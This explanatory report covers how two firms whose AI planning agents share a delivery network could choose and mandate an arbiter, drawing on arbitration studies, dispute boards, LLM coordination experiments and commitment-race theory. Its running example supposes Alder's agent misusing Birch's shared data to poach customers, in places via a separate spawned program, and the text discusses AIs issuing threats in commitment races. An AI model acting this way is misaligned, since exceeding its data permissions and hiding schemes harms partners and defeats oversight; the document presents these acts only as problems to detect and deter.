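Under the usual list procedure, both firms receive the same list of an odd number of names. Each firm strikes just under half of them and ranks the rest without seeing the other's reply. The agency discards every name that either firm struck and appoints the remaining candidate with the best combined rank, drawing lots if there is a tie. With five names, each firm strikes two, so at least one always remains.

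Suppose the list contains Adeyemi, Brandt, Castro, Dahl and Eriksen. Alder ranks them in that order and Birch in reverse. Alder strikes Dahl and Eriksen, Birch strikes Adeyemi and Brandt, and Castro, the third choice of both, gets the job. Neither firm could do better by lying, because Castro is the best candidate each can get once the other has struck two names.

A firm can gain by lying when the two partly agree. Suppose both think Adeyemi and Brandt are the best two, followed by Castro, Dahl and Eriksen, but Alder prefers Adeyemi and Birch prefers Brandt. If both are honest, they both strike Dahl and Eriksen, and the agency has to toss a coin between the two favorites. Alder can do better by striking Brandt and Eriksen, as if Brandt were unacceptable, and relying on Birch to strike Dahl. Adeyemi then wins. But Birch can do the same to Adeyemi, and if both firms try it, they eliminate both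 favorites.

| | Birch is honest | Birch strikes Adeyemi and Eriksen |
|---|---|---|
| **Alder is honest** | Coin toss between Adeyemi and Brandt | Brandt |
| **Alder strikes Brandt and Eriksen** | Adeyemi | Castro |

If Birch is certain that Alder will strike Brandt, Birch's best reply is to be honest, because it prefers Adeyemi to Castro. Each firm therefore gains by convincing its rival that it will strike the rival's favorite no matter what, which creates a small commitment race.

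De Clippel, Eliaz and Knight studied this procedure, which they call veto-rank, in *On the Selection of Arbitrators* (2014). They wanted a procedure that never selects a candidate when another would be better for both parties, and never gives either party a candidate from below the middle of its own ranking. Veto-rank has both properties if the parties are honest. But de Clippel and colleagues proved that when parties reply simultaneously, no procedure can guarantee both properties in equilibrium for every pair of rankings.

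De Clippel and colleagues propose a procedure they call shortlisting, in which one party picks three of the five names and the other appoints one of those three. Any three names include at least one of the second party's top three, so the second party never has to accept worse than its third choice. The first party can protect itself equally well by listing its own top three. De Clippel and colleagues proved that no other two-step procedure guarantees both properties whichever party goes first.

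If the firms' rankings are fully opposed, Alder would shortlist Adeyemi, Brandt and Castro, and Birch would appoint Castro. If both firms like Adeyemi and Brandt, Alder would shortlist Adeyemi, Dahl and Eriksen, and Birch would appoint Adeyemi. Going first is an advantage in the second case, so the firms should toss a coin to decide who does.

### Testing the procedures with students

De Clippel and colleagues tried both procedures on 158 students at New York University. Over 40 rounds with changing partners, the students chose among five options that paid each of them between nothing and $1. Partners knew each other's rankings of the options. The researchers counted an outcome as bad if another option was better for both students or if either student ranked it fourth or fifth.

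| How the two rankings compared | Students who were honest under veto-rank | Bad outcomes under veto-rank | Bad outcomes under shortlisting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully opposed | 50% | 27% | 18% |
| Same top two in a different order | 43% | 9% | 3% |
| Opposite favorites, same second choice | 31% | 12% | 11% |
| One student's favorite was the other's last choice, with some agreement elsewhere | 26% | 21% | 10% |

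Inexperience explains many of the bad outcomes with fully opposed rankings. Under veto-rank, the rate of bad outcomes fell from 41% among students who faced those rankings early in the session to 11% among those who faced them late. Practice did not help with the other rankings, where bad outcomes became slightly more common later in the session.

Shortlisting did better in every row, but the difference in the third is too small to be reliable. In that row, some students shortlisted their own favorite with two options that were bad for both, although they could have offered the shared second choice. Their partners sometimes retaliated by picking one of the bad options, at a cost to themselves. The financial gain from shortlisting was also small. When the students had the same top two, each pair earned about $1.72 per round under shortlisting and $1.67 under veto-rank.

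De Clippel and colleagues also studied real arbitrations from the New Jersey Public Employment Relations Commission, which used veto-rank. Unions and employers often struck the same names, so their rankings were not fully opposed. In 249 instances, an employer ranked the same two arbitrators in two cases, and neither arbitrator had served in between. The employer reversed their order in about a third of these instances. De Clippel and colleagues treat this as a hint of strategic ranking, but an employer might honestly want a different arbitrator for a different kind of case.

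The better procedure depends on what the parties know about each other. De Clippel and colleagues cite an unpublished paper by Bloom and Cavanagh, who showed that honesty is an equilibrium under veto-rank if each party considers every possible ranking by the other equally likely. Alder and Birch could therefore use veto-rank to choose their first arbiter, when they know little about each other's preferences, but shortlisting would be safer after several years together.

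### Dispute boards

Construction firms have long used standing dispute boards as arbiters for problems that nobody planned for. The owner and the contractor appoint one or three people to the board at the start of a project. The board meets with them regularly, often at the site, to follow progress and give informal opinions on problems before they grow. If the parties still cannot settle a dispute, the board issues a recommendation or a binding decision, which a dissatisfied party can usually challenge in arbitration or court.

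*The Effectiveness of Dispute Boards* (Glover, 2025) traces the use of dispute boards to the second bore of the Eisenhower Tunnel in Colorado, which went out to bid in 1975. Claims over the first bore had cost the state about $50 million. For the second, the state appointed a board of two engineers and a lawyer. The board had no disputes to deal with for over two years and eventually received four minor claims, the largest for $550,000. It may not deserve all the credit, since both sides were anxious not to repeat the experience of the first bore.

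Most of the evidence on dispute boards comes from people who favor them. The most impressive figures are from a 2018 survey by the Dispute Resolution Board Foundation, which promotes dispute boards and whose president is Glover. The survey covered 231 projects and 512 decisions or recommendations. The parties complied immediately with 66% of these and took only 32 to arbitration, where arbitrators overturned seven. Glover points out that this is just 1.4% of all the decisions, but it is 22% of those that an arbitrator reviewed. Parties presumably challenge the decisions that look weakest, so the error rate among the others is probably lower, but the survey cannot show how much lower.

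Public transport departments have less reason to flatter the boards. A 2002 audit of the Florida department's program found that projects with boards finished 11.5 days late on average, while 60 projects without them finished 105.3 days late. Cost overruns were 12% with boards and 18% without. But the overruns in dollars and in percentages together imply that the projects with boards were much larger, so the department may have managed them more carefully.

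California's department recorded its boards' recommendations on 1,182 issues. The boards favored the contractor on 48% of them and the department on 37%, and split the remaining 15%. The department accepted 57% of the recommendations that went against it, and contractors accepted 44% of those that went against them. Although both sides could reject recommendations and often did, arbitration filings fell from 57 in 1998 to an average of 17 a year between 2013 and 2017.

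Nazzini and Macedo Moreira's survey is the broadest, with 213 respondents who reported 4,019 boards between 2018 and 2023. Most said that at most 10% of cases went on to arbitration or litigation. The answers are self-reported, and several respondents may have counted the same board. Half of the individuals, a group that could include board members and lawyers, called boards extremely useful for avoiding disputes, while the most common answer among companies and other organizations that use boards was "somewhat useful".

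A standing board would appeal to Alder and Birch mainly because it would already know the network when trouble started. If it met the planning agents every month and read their logs, it could ask why Birch's best customers kept moving to the end of the afternoon, even if Birch had not noticed. A board appointed after a complaint could not do this, and the firms would have to choose its members during a quarrel.

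The construction record is less informative about hidden cheating. Survey respondents named changes by the client, the client's lack of information or decisiveness, and poor contract administration as the most frequent causes of disputes. Both sides can usually see these problems. Boards seem to deal well with visible problems that the contract did not settle, but there is little evidence on how often they discover a scheme that one side is hiding.

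### The American Arbitration Association's AI Arbitrator

Software could watch a delivery network more closely than a panel that meets every few months, but the best-known AI arbiter so far has a much narrower job. In *AAA-ICDR® AI Arbitrator Now Available for Documents-Only Construction Cases* (2025), the American Arbitration Association (AAA), a large provider of arbitration services, announced that its system could take two-party construction disputes that need no witnesses. The law firm Mayer Brown (2025) reports that the AAA trained the system on more than 1,500 construction awards.

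A case goes through these steps, which the AAA describes on its page *AI Arbitrator*:

1. Both parties agree to use the system and submit their arguments, evidence and legal authorities.
2. The AI summarizes the claims, exhibits, law and main issues, and the parties correct the summaries or comment on them.
3. The AI analyzes the main issues. A human arbitrator reviews the analysis and gives the AI feedback.
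4. The AI drafts an award. The human arbitrator revises it, takes the final decision and issues the award.

The parties never see the AI's analysis of the issues or its draft award, so they cannot tell how much the human arbitrator changed. If Alder and Birch used a similar arrangement, they could ask for the draft along with the final award, to see whether the human arbitrator corrects the AI or merely signs its draft.

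The AAA advertises that its AI arbitrator makes decisions 20 to 25% faster and saves at least 35%. It also told Bloomberg Government that cases could take 30 to 45 days instead of 60 to 75, which would be 40 to 50% faster (*Robot Arbitrators Spark Conflicts Over AI in Dispute Resolution*, 2026). These figures had not been tested on real cases by March 2026, because the system had not yet issued its first award, according to Quinn Emanuel's *The AI Arbitrator* (2026). One reason was that both parties must consent. *Excitement, Tinged With Skepticism, Over AAA's AI Arbitrator* (Simson, 2026) reports that lawyers were interested but reluctant to go first.

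The law is another obstacle. On September 30, 2026, California's governor signed a bill that bars arbitrators from delegating any part of their decision-making to generative AI. The AAA opposed the bill, according to a California Assembly analysis. While it was pending, Daily Journal's *AI in ADR* warned that it would make the AI Arbitrator "virtually unusable" in the state. The AAA maintains that a human always decides, so a court may have to settle whether drafting an award counts as decision-making. Law360's *AI Use In Arbitration Faces Red-Line Questions* reports that a Canadian decision has already set aside an award for relying too heavily on AI.

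Firms that want a court to enforce their arbiter's awards should keep a human in charge for now. Bloomberg Government quotes the law professor Amy Schmitz, who doubts that US federal law would make an award enforceable if no human had signed off on it. Court enforcement matters less if the firms have already deposited the money for fines, because the arbiter can then pay the winner without a court.

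AI arbiters are easier for the firms to test before selection than human ones. A human candidate might agree to judge 20 staged schemes, which is too few to estimate precisely what share they would catch. A model can judge 200, and if it catches 80% of them, the margin of error is about 6 percentage points. The firms can also submit each case twice with their names swapped to see whether the ruling changes.

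### Verified models in secure hardware

Those tests are of little use if a different model decides the real cases. Ciliberto and colleagues' contracts specify the model and prompt that serve as the expert, but someone has to run the model. If Alder runs it, Birch cannot tell whether Alder has changed the prompt, and Birch has to send its customer data to a competitor's computer.

One proposed solution is to run the model inside a trusted execution environment, a protected part of a computer whose contents even the machine's owner is not supposed to be able to read or change. It would work roughly as follows:

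1. The firms agree on a package containing the model, the prompt and the program that runs them. Each firm computes a fingerprint of the package, a short code that changes if any part of the package does.
2. The hardware loads the package, computes its fingerprint and signs it with a key that the manufacturer built into the chip.
3. Each firm checks the signature and compares the fingerprint with its own. If they match, it sends its evidence in encrypted form, so that only the program inside can read it.
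4. The program issues a signed ruling and erases the evidence.

If the hardware is sound, the signature proves which code ran, so Birch knows that the ruling came from exactly the model and prompt the firms tested. The firms still have to trust the chip's manufacturer. Researchers have also repeatedly extracted secrets from this kind of hardware, especially when they had physical access to the machine, so neither Alder nor Birch should host it.

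A signature does not prove that the ruling was fair or that the evidence was complete. If the model favors whoever writes the longer submission, the hardware will still sign its biased rulings. Alder could also leave out the planning logs that show why the parcels were late, unless the contract requires the planner to send its logs directly to the protected program.

Privacy also has limits, because a ruling can reveal evidence. If the arbiter explained that Alder had targeted Birch's forty most profitable customers, Alder would learn that its guess about those customers was right. The firms could restrict the output to a verdict and a fine, but then the agents would learn less about how to behave next time. As a compromise, the arbiter could give its reasons without naming customers or amounts.

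### Signs of a bad choice

An appointee who always sides with the firm that appointed them is a bad choice even if the chair is excellent. If each firm picks one, their votes cancel out and the chair decides every case alone, so the firms pay for two votes that make no difference. Some agreement is normal, because firms appoint people whose views they like. An appointee's vote is more revealing when the appointing firm has a weak argument. Before confirming the panel, the firms can run a few mock cases like this and replace any appointee who sides with the firm that appointed them in all of them.

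An arbiter who always splits the difference rewards exaggerated claims. Suppose Birch has lost 4 and the arbiter awards half of every claim. Birch will claim 8 to get its 4 back. But a firm that has lost nothing can also claim 8 and receive 4, so both firms will soon be inventing losses. An even record of wins and losses can result from splitting the difference, so it is evidence of fairness only if the cases were evenly balanced too.

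The firms should ask former parties about a candidate, particularly those who lost. In Nazzini and Macedo Moreira's survey, 83% of individuals said they very rarely suspected a board's chair of bias, but only 48% of organizations said the same. A reference from another arbitrator may therefore be more favorable than one from a company that had to pay.

Other signs appear during the negotiations. A candidate may refuse to name past clients or to judge a staged case. One firm may insist on a particular person without being able to explain why, or may predict that person's rulings far better than its partner can. In any of these cases, Alder and Birch should go back to the list, even if it delays the first delivery by a week.

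## Choosing an arbiter with little or no communication

Alder and Birch can spend another week on the list because their agents can talk, but some agents have to coordinate with few messages or none, which is called low-bandwidth coordination. A storm may cut the link between two planners that have to act within the hour, or two programs may represent clients whose affairs they must keep private. Even an excellent arbiter is useless if only one agent follows her, so each agent has to guess which arbiter the other will follow.

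### How people match choices without talking

Schelling points are named after the economist Thomas Schelling, who wrote in *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960) that people find them by looking for a clue that each expects the other to use. When he asked people where they would go to meet somebody in New York if they hadn't agreed on a place, a majority chose Grand Central Station. Thousands of other places would have worked as well, but nobody expects a partner to think of them.

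A clue can work even if it favors one side. *Focal points in experimental bargaining games* recounts Schelling's example of two armies that halt at the same landmark although their commanders never communicate. One army may end up with more land, but each commander expects the other to stop there and sees no better line that both would accept. An agent might likewise accept a less favorable arbiter because it expects its partner to pick her.

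Mehta, Starmer and Sugden (1994), in *The Nature of Salience*, studied how people coordinate without communicating by asking students simple questions, such as to name a number or a color. Students who could give any answer they liked most often wrote 7 and blue. Those trying to match an unknown partner most often wrote 1 and red, and they agreed with each other far more. They had evidently set aside their own favorites and looked for the answer a partner would also look for. An agent choosing an arbiter should likewise name the candidate its partner will expect it to name, even if it thinks another is better.

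Economists have two main theories of how people find that answer. In cognitive hierarchy theories, a player imagines what someone who isn't thinking strategically would pick, and responds to that. In team reasoning, a player looks for a rule that would lead everyone to the same choice if they all followed it, such as "take the odd one out".

The two can lead to different choices. In *Failing to utilize potentially effective focal points*, Gneezy and Rottenstreich (2024) gave students in San Diego three cards, two naming American presidents and one naming a Chinese city. Two students who chose the same card earned $5 each. Other students had to match on the card that differed from the rest.

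| Cards | Students who chose the city when trying to match | Chance that two students matched | Students who chose the city when looking for the different card |
|---|---|---|---|
| Buchanan, Pierce, Tianjin | 64% | 47% | 87% |
| Buchanan, Pierce, Shanghai | 74% | 58% | 94% |
| Lincoln, Washington, Shanghai | 38% | 33% | 92% |
| Lincoln, Washington, Tianjin | 22% | 34% | 80% |

Most students used the city to coordinate when the presidents were obscure. With famous presidents, they matched about as often as if they had drawn cards at random, although the city was just as easy to single out. People choosing an arbiter from a shortlist of two celebrated judges and one engineer could similarly split between the judges, whereas nearly all of them would choose the engineer if they had agreed to pick the odd one out.

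### A good arbiter or an obvious one

Suppose two agents must pick the same arbiter from five candidates, none of whom stands out. If both pick the same candidate, the result is worth 10, whichever candidate it is. Otherwise it is worth 0. If the agents pick at random, they have a one in five chance of matching, so the expected value is 2.

If there is also a famous candidate who is worth only 7 but whom each agent picks with probability 0.9, both agents pick her with probability 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81. Her expected value is then 0.81 × 7 = 5.67, nearly three times that of the better arbiter.

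If each agent independently picks an arbiter worth v with probability p, the expected value is p² × v. Because p is squared, this value drops considerably when the arbiter is even slightly less obvious. If p falls to 0.7, the famous arbiter's expected value is only 3.43, and if p falls below about 0.53, the agents would do better to pick at random from the other five.

A three-bit message removes the problem. It can distinguish eight options, which is enough to identify one of the five good candidates and restore the full 10. Even if one message in ten is lost and the receiver then guesses at random among the five, the average is 9.2. An agent with any channel should therefore use it first to name an arbiter.

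The message works only if both agents number the candidates the same way. But if they do, they may not need the message, because the first name on the list already stands out. Alder and Birch can use this while their agents can still talk, by adding a line to the contract that names an arbiter and two substitutes in order. Both agents would then know whom to follow if the link failed.

### What language models find obvious

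AI agents might not notice the same clues as people. *Tacit Coordination of Large Language Models* (Aharon, La Malfa and colleagues, 2026) tested more than 20 models on 28 multiple-choice questions that economists had earlier put to people in Amsterdam and Nottingham. The main comparison covered seven models whose weights anyone can download. Each model answered every question 90 times, with the options in three different orders. When trying to match answers, the models did as well as people on the Amsterdam questions but clearly worse on the Nottingham ones.

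In one Nottingham question, the options were five prizes: champagne, chocolate, money, a trophy and nothing. People trying to match overwhelmingly chose money, so two random answers agreed 87% of the time. The models most often chose chocolate and agreed 54% of the time. In another question, people settled on Florida from a list of four American states and Ontario, while the models tended to choose whichever option came first, which is a poor way to match when each player may see a different order.

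Changing the instructions helped, but which instruction worked depended on the question. When the models were told to answer as someone from Nottingham would, they nearly always chose Saturday night from a list of times in the week, as people did, and matched 95% of the time. That prompt did not help with the list of states, but when the models were told to pick the option most unlike the others, they chose Ontario and matched one another about as often as people had matched on Florida. A model following that instruction would coordinate well with other models but badly with people.

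More reasoning did not help and sometimes made things worse. When asked to choose among 1978, 1979, 1980, 1981 and 2000, people mostly guessed that others would choose 2000, but many models chose 1979 because it is the only prime number in the list. With the prompt about Nottingham and a high reasoning setting, one model often chose 1978, the year the local football club won the league. Similarly, an agent that reasons at length about which arbiter to choose could find a clever reason to pick one its partner would never consider.

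Models from the same family matched each other more often, because their answers varied less. But when Aharon and colleagues pooled people's answers with those of one model, the pooled answers usually matched each other less often than the people's answers alone did. If Alder's agent might have to coordinate with a human dispatcher at Birch, the firms should test that pairing separately.

A smaller experiment, *Can LLMs coordinate?*, used open questions, which are closer to choosing an arbiter from everybody in the world. Five reasoning models released in 2025, each from a different company, answered 75 prompts and earned a point for every other model that gave exactly the same answer. They did well on concrete prompts such as "A capital in Europe", where they chose Paris. GPT-5 scored best, averaging 1.84 out of a possible 4, so it matched any one of the others about 46% of the time. At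 that rate, an arbiter worth 7 would bring about 3.2 on average. The models did not all agree on "an AI model", which is discouraging for agents that hope to settle on an AI arbiter without talking. Newer models may do better, but agents can choose from a short list so that they don't depend on that.

Conventions can also form without anyone planning them. ScienceAlert's *1000 AI Agents Started Agreeing Without Anyone Telling Them To* describes a study in which populations of up to 1,000 agents came to favor one of two meaningless options, with no leader and no reward for agreeing. A population of agents might drift toward one arbiter in the same way. But if the agents start with no reason to prefer one arbiter over another, the one they settle on may not be good, and they will have trouble switching once they have come to expect it.

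### When the parties prefer different arbiters

In most of these experiments, both players were equally happy with any match. *The Power of Focal Points Is Limited* (Crawford, Gneezy and Rottenstreich, 2008) also tested games in which they were not. In one game, two students imagine choosing separately between the famous Sears Tower and another Chicago skyscraper (the instructions are in the paper's web appendix). Players often coordinated on famous or otherwise striking labels when their payoffs were equal, but when the payoffs differed even slightly between them, the labels lost much of their effect and players frequently failed to match.

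A slight difference in what an arbiter is worth to each agent can leave both much worse off. Suppose one arbiter is worth 10 to Alder and 9 to Birch, and another is worth 9 to Alder and 10 to Birch. If the agents ignore fame, the only equilibrium that treats them alike has each picking its own favorite with probability 10/19, or about 53%. They then match about half the time, and each expects about 4.7. They would do better with the famous arbiter from before, who was worth 7 to each and gave each an expected 5.67. Agents that cannot talk should therefore give up some quality for a candidate who suits both equally well.

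Language models also seem to have difficulty with these games. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, reports that several older models cooperated at least as readily as people in the prisoner's dilemma but did worse than people in coordination games such as Bach or Stravinsky, in which two players want to attend a concert together but prefer different ones. GPT-4, a model from 2023, coordinated better in this kind of game when researchers asked it to predict its partner's move before choosing its own. Anyone who sets up an agent to choose an arbiter could easily add that step to its instructions.

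Conflicts are easier to handle when the players can divide things up. Aharon and colleagues also used a game in which two players each occupy a square on a board and privately assign each of several scattered disks to one player or the other. If they agree on a disk, its owner receives its value, and if they disagree, both lose a fifth of that value. The obvious solution is to give each disk to the nearer player, and the model GPT-oss-120B played much like this. When it was paired with students' recorded moves, the two players' combined total over ten boards was about 61, compared with 51 for two students.

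Alder and Birch could use the same idea. If the firms prefer different arbiters, each firm's choice could handle disputes at the depots it owns. Both agents can easily see who owns a depot, and neither has to give up its favorite entirely. The rule would need an exception for disputes that involve several depots.

### A shared religion and the Beagle Channel

Ngo's example of an obvious arbiter was the central figure of a religion that both agents follow. Argentina and Chile came close to a real case when they disputed three small islands at the eastern end of the Beagle Channel, near the tip of South America. In 1971 they submitted to arbitration under the British Crown by a court of five international judges. The 1977 award gave the islands to Chile. Argentina declared it void in January 1978, and by December the two countries were preparing for war.

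That month their foreign ministers agreed on Pope John Paul II as a mediator, but Argentina's military government overruled its minister. Shortly before Christmas, when Argentine forces were ready to attack, the Pope offered to send an envoy, and both governments accepted. In January 1979 they formally asked him to mediate and promised not to use force.

Both countries were overwhelmingly Catholic, which helps explain why the Pope was acceptable when a panel of eminent lawyers had just failed. Either government would have been embarrassed to turn him away. The case supports Ngo's view that a shared tradition can supply an arbiter whom both sides recognize immediately.

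The papal example is weaker evidence that agents can choose an arbiter without communication. The governments had ambassadors, held meetings and received an offer from the Pope, so neither had to guess whom the other would pick. Agents that only model their arbiter must work out its answer in advance, but the governments could not have done so because nobody could have deduced a sea border from Catholic doctrine.

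The Pope helped prevent a war as a shared arbiter, but he was also a mediator in the everyday sense, with no power to decide. In December 1980 he proposed that Chile keep the islands and that the two countries share rights in the surrounding sea. Chile accepted, but Argentina did not. They did not sign a treaty until 1984, after Argentina had lost the Falklands War and returned to civilian rule.

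### Advice from behind a veil of ignorance

Agents with no religion or history in common need an arbiter that any reasoner could find. One candidate is a version of the agent that doesn't know which party it is. Philosophers call reasoning from this position reasoning behind a veil of ignorance. Deferring to such an arbiter is one way to read Ngo's remark that updateless decision theory is a special case of choosing an arbiter.

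In the earlier example, one agent would gain 4 by defecting and the other would lose 12. An agent that knows it would receive the 4 is tempted to defect, but one that thinks it is equally likely to be on either side expects 0.5 × 4 − 0.5 × 12 = −4 and would advise against defecting. If both agents reason this way, they reach the same advice without exchanging a message.

*Richard Ngo's Shortform* arrives at such a veil by revising a simpler idea several times. Agents that want to act as one could maximize a weighted sum of their goals and bargain over the weights. But they may hold different beliefs, so the weights should shift toward whichever agent predicts the future better. They could also gain from trades across situations that they did not end up in, so each should keep the promises it would have made before learning its situation. This tempts each agent to claim that it promised early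 on to accept only deals that are good for it. Ngo proposes that agents also keep the promises they would have made before knowing who they were or what they valued, because they would then have wanted to avoid a contest of such claims.

An agent that knows nothing about itself needs a prior, a set of starting probabilities for who it might turn out to be. Ngo suggests using one that is obvious, easy for many kinds of agents to reason about, and beyond suspicion of favoring a particular party. Ngo concedes that the resulting calculation is completely intractable, so real agents would have to use a rough version, such as an equal chance of being either firm.

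### Schelling goodness

Andrew Critch (2026), in *Schelling Goodness, and Shared Morality as a Goal*, describes something closer to an enormous jury. Each member of a population of beings is asked the same question separately and chooses from a fixed set of answers. They all try to give the most common answer, and this is common knowledge, meaning that everybody knows it, everybody knows that everybody knows it, and so on. Critch defines the population's Schelling answer as the one that most members give.

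For moral questions, Critch imagines the widest possible population, the members of successful civilizations anywhere in the universe. They share no landmarks or history, only what any civilization must learn to survive and grow. An act is Schelling-good if these beings would converge on calling it good. Critch stresses that calling an act Schelling-good is a claim about what they would say, and that the act might still not be good.

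The problem of meeting a friend in Paris without an agreed place shows why a large population helps. If you lose your phone, your friend may have sent you directions and expect you to follow them. If the whole city's network fails, you both know that you must guess, and the Eiffel Tower becomes a much safer choice. If ten strangers join you and everyone wants to be where the largest group is, it becomes an even safer choice.

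Part of this is statistics. If 60% of a population lean toward one of two answers, a single person gives that answer 60% of the time, but the answer wins a majority in about 75% of random groups of 11 and about 98% of random groups of 101. The rest is what Critch calls the Schelling participation effect. When guessing has a downside, people join in only if they are confident enough. A larger group makes the common answer easier to predict, so more people take part, which makes everybody else more confident. Critch says that this starts only once individuals pass some minimum level of confidence, so it cannot help when nobody has any idea of the answer.

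Critch's main example is stealing, defined broadly as violating another agent's resource boundaries without permission, in a way that predictably upsets expectations about who controls what. It is easy to explain why civilizations would call stealing bad, since their members cannot plan if they must constantly guard everything they use, and it is hard to imagine a civilization that openly called it good. Beings trying to agree would notice this difference and expect others to notice it too, so they would settle on "bad".

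Alder's agent could consider how this jury would judge its plan without contacting anybody. Birch shared its data so that the planner could route parcels, and using that data to take Birch's customers fits Critch's definition of stealing fairly well.

The jury is much less useful for details. In Critch's sense, "bad" means only that something counts against an act, so the jury's verdict would not settle how large a fine should be, or whether a small misuse of data is acceptable in an emergency. An agent can also be misled by simple arguments. Critch imagines a question on which 10% of the population say "good" and 20% say "bad" for easily understood reasons, while 70% say "good" for a reason that is hard to follow. An agent that understands only the easy reasons would wrongly guess "bad". A being can also recognize the Schelling answer without acting on it.

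Critch supports the participation effect with thought experiments and informal trials on groups of strangers, so its size is uncertain. But the method doesn't have to achieve much on broad questions with two answers, because even random guesses match half the time.

### Racing to choose the veil

Agents that reason from behind a veil must still choose which veil to use. Suppose Alder gains 4 from a practice and Birch loses 6, and Alder carries three quarters of the parcels. If each agent imagines an equal chance of being either firm, the practice has an expected value of −1, and they forbid it. If the chance is proportional to the number of parcels, the expected value is 0.75 × 4 − 0.25 × 6 = 1.5, and they allow it. The agents could also weight the firms by staff or by money invested, or include everyone the deliveries affect. All five veils are simple, and a neutral observer might call any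 of them obvious.

This was another forum user's main objection in reply to Ngo. If most minds consider five priors obvious and each prior favors different agents, an agent could bind itself early to the one it likes best and leave the others to adapt. Agents would then compete over the veil itself, even though it was supposed to prevent such competition. Ngo suggested that symmetric promises avoid such races, but the objector answered that agents could also race over whether to limit themselves to symmetric promises.

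The same user also objected that an agent behind a veil might still favor aggressive commitments if it could turn out to be a powerful agent with much to gain from them. Ngo replied that if the gains to the powerful outweigh the losses to the weak, aggression seems to be the best outcome. The user did not accept this, because an agent whose utility rises exponentially with the number of paperclips would then outweigh everybody else. Ngo's reply also does not answer the first objection, since agents behind all five veils could reject aggression while the veils still favored different parties.

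Daniel Kokotajlo (2019), in *The Commitment Races problem*, explains why such contests are dangerous. He considers agents that choose actions only for their consequences and ignore how a situation came about. They give in to a credible threat when resisting would be worse for them, and they make threats when they expect others to give in. In the game of chicken, two drivers race toward each other and the first to swerve loses. A driver can win by visibly throwing out the steering wheel, but if both do it at once, they crash. The advantage of committing first tempts agents to commit before they have thought carefully or learned much about each other.

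AIs with good intentions may still end up in conflict. In Kokotajlo's example, two AIs each resolve to punish bullies severely but judge what counts as bullying by different standards of fairness. One uses the Nash bargaining solution, which maximizes the product of the two sides' gains. The other uses the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution, which gives each side the same fraction of the most it could gain.

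Suppose Alder and Birch have ten spare van-days a week to divide, and Alder can use at most six. The Nash solution gives each firm five. The Kalai-Smorodinsky solution gives Alder 3.75 and Birch 6.25, so that each receives 62.5% of its maximum. If Alder's agent has committed to the Nash solution and Birch's to the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution, the two agents demand 11.25 van-days in total, and each regards the other as a bully it must punish.

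Kokotajlo is not certain that commitment races will be a serious problem, and the forum user who objected to Ngo thought that an obvious veil might prevent most of them in practice. A commitment influences others only if they can see or predict it, and it wins a race only if its maker cannot easily take it back. Companies under ordinary contract law can usually renegotiate, so they face less danger than agents that can rewrite their own code and predict each other closely. Alder and Birch can reduce the temptation to race by settling on a simple veil before either has worked out which veil would favor it.

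### Delaying commitments

Another approach gives hasty agents time to change their minds. In the "boomerang" protocol, agents register their commitments on a shared system, and no commitment becomes binding until a fixed period has passed.

Suppose the period is an hour. At 9:00 Alder's agent commits to accepting only Adeyemi as arbiter. At 9:01 Birch's agent, which has not yet seen this, commits to accepting only Brandt. Within an hour of committing, each agent sends the system a coded decision to keep or withdraw its commitment, which nobody can read until that hour is over. An agent may make its decision depend on another's only if it committed later. Birch's agent can therefore decide to withdraw if Alder's agent keeps its commitment. Alder's agent keeps it, so Birch's agent withdraws and both follow Adeyemi.

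The firms avoid a deadlock, but Alder wins by being a minute faster. An additional rule lets them look for a better arbiter. During the hour, Birch's agent could propose Castro, whom both firms might prefer to Adeyemi. Alder's agent could then withdraw its commitment, on condition that Birch's agent keeps to the new proposal.

The protocol reduces many races to one at the start. It needs a system that records when each commitment arrived. Agents must also find it harder to bind themselves anywhere else, or an agent in a hurry will bypass the protocol. Agents that cannot exchange messages at all cannot use it.

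### Making disagreement less costly

If agents still cannot settle on an arbiter, they may be able to make the failure less harmful. The Center on Long-Term Risk is studying safe Pareto improvements. These changes to how agents bargain leave every party better off, whatever strategies they started with, and do not require the agents to agree on what is fair.

In one version, agents make the same demands as before, but if bargaining fails, they simulate the conflict and accept the simulated outcome. Suppose Alder and Birch would each withdraw their vans until the other accepted their candidate, and each would lose 5 before Birch gave in. If both trust the simulation, they appoint Alder's candidate immediately and keep the vans running. Birch still gets an arbiter it dislikes, but both firms avoid the loss of 5.

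Another version uses a surrogate goal. An agent designs its successor to care slightly more about some new, otherwise unimportant thing than about its real goal. Anyone who wants to threaten the successor will then target that thing, so carrying out the threat does less real damage.

Making conflict less harmful may tempt agents to demand more. Birch might refuse to take part if it expected Alder to become more stubborn once a standoff did no harm. The Center on Long-Term Risk discusses one remedy, in which each agent makes the same demands it would have made if its partner had refused to take part. The partner must be able to verify this, which in the existing theory means checking precisely how the agent's program would have responded to other commitments.

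The agents may also insist on different safe Pareto improvements. Alder might want to simulate a standoff over vans, which it would win, while Birch prefers to simulate one over depots. Researchers have found conditions under which agents would choose the same improvement, but these include assumptions about what an agent believes its partner would do after refusing. Two firms with lawyers and a shared code repository might be able to check these assumptions. Agents that can send only a three-bit message would do better to use it to name an arbiter.

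## Writing the arbiter's mandate

After choosing an arbiter, the parties have to agree on its mandate, the terms that set what it may decide, by what standard and with what effect. Agents that can send each other only a few bits would have to adopt a standard mandate that someone had already published. Alder and Birch have time to write their own, and arbitration law fills in much of what they leave out. The United Nations commission on trade law wrote a Model Law on International Commercial Arbitration (UNCITRAL, 1985) that many countries have copied into their statutes.

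### Which matters the arbiter may decide

The Model Law lets parties submit to arbitration all or some of the disputes that arise from a defined relationship, whether contractual or not. If Alder and Birch limit the arbiter to "disputes about the meaning of this contract", Alder can object that a complaint about late deliveries is outside the mandate because nobody disputes what the delivery window means. The firms need a broader mandate, such as "any dispute arising from the joint delivery network, whether or not this contract mentions the conduct".

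The clause should also cover the acts of any program that an agent starts or instructs. Otherwise Alder's agent could have a separate program call Birch's customers. A proposal for agreements between AI companies deals with this risk by having each side expressly tell its agents that the agreement binds them, and by resolving ambiguities in favor of tighter limits on the agents.

Each firm will want to exclude some matters, such as its business in other regions, but the exclusions should be narrow. If the firms excluded "pricing", the arbiter could do nothing about the discounts Alder offers to Birch's best customers.

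Under the Model Law, the arbiter is the first to decide whether a dispute falls within the mandate. A party must object by the time it submits its defense, and if the arbiter rules against it at that stage, the party has 30 days to ask a court to review the ruling. The arbiter can continue with the case in the meantime, so Alder could not stop a case just by claiming that it falls outside the mandate.

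### By what standard

Under the Model Law, an arbiter applies the law the parties chose, follows the contract and takes trade customs into account. It may decide *ex aequo et bono* (according to what is right and fair) only if the parties have expressly authorized it. The parties can also state principles for the arbiter to apply, which gives it more discretion than a strict reading of the text but less than a general power to be fair.

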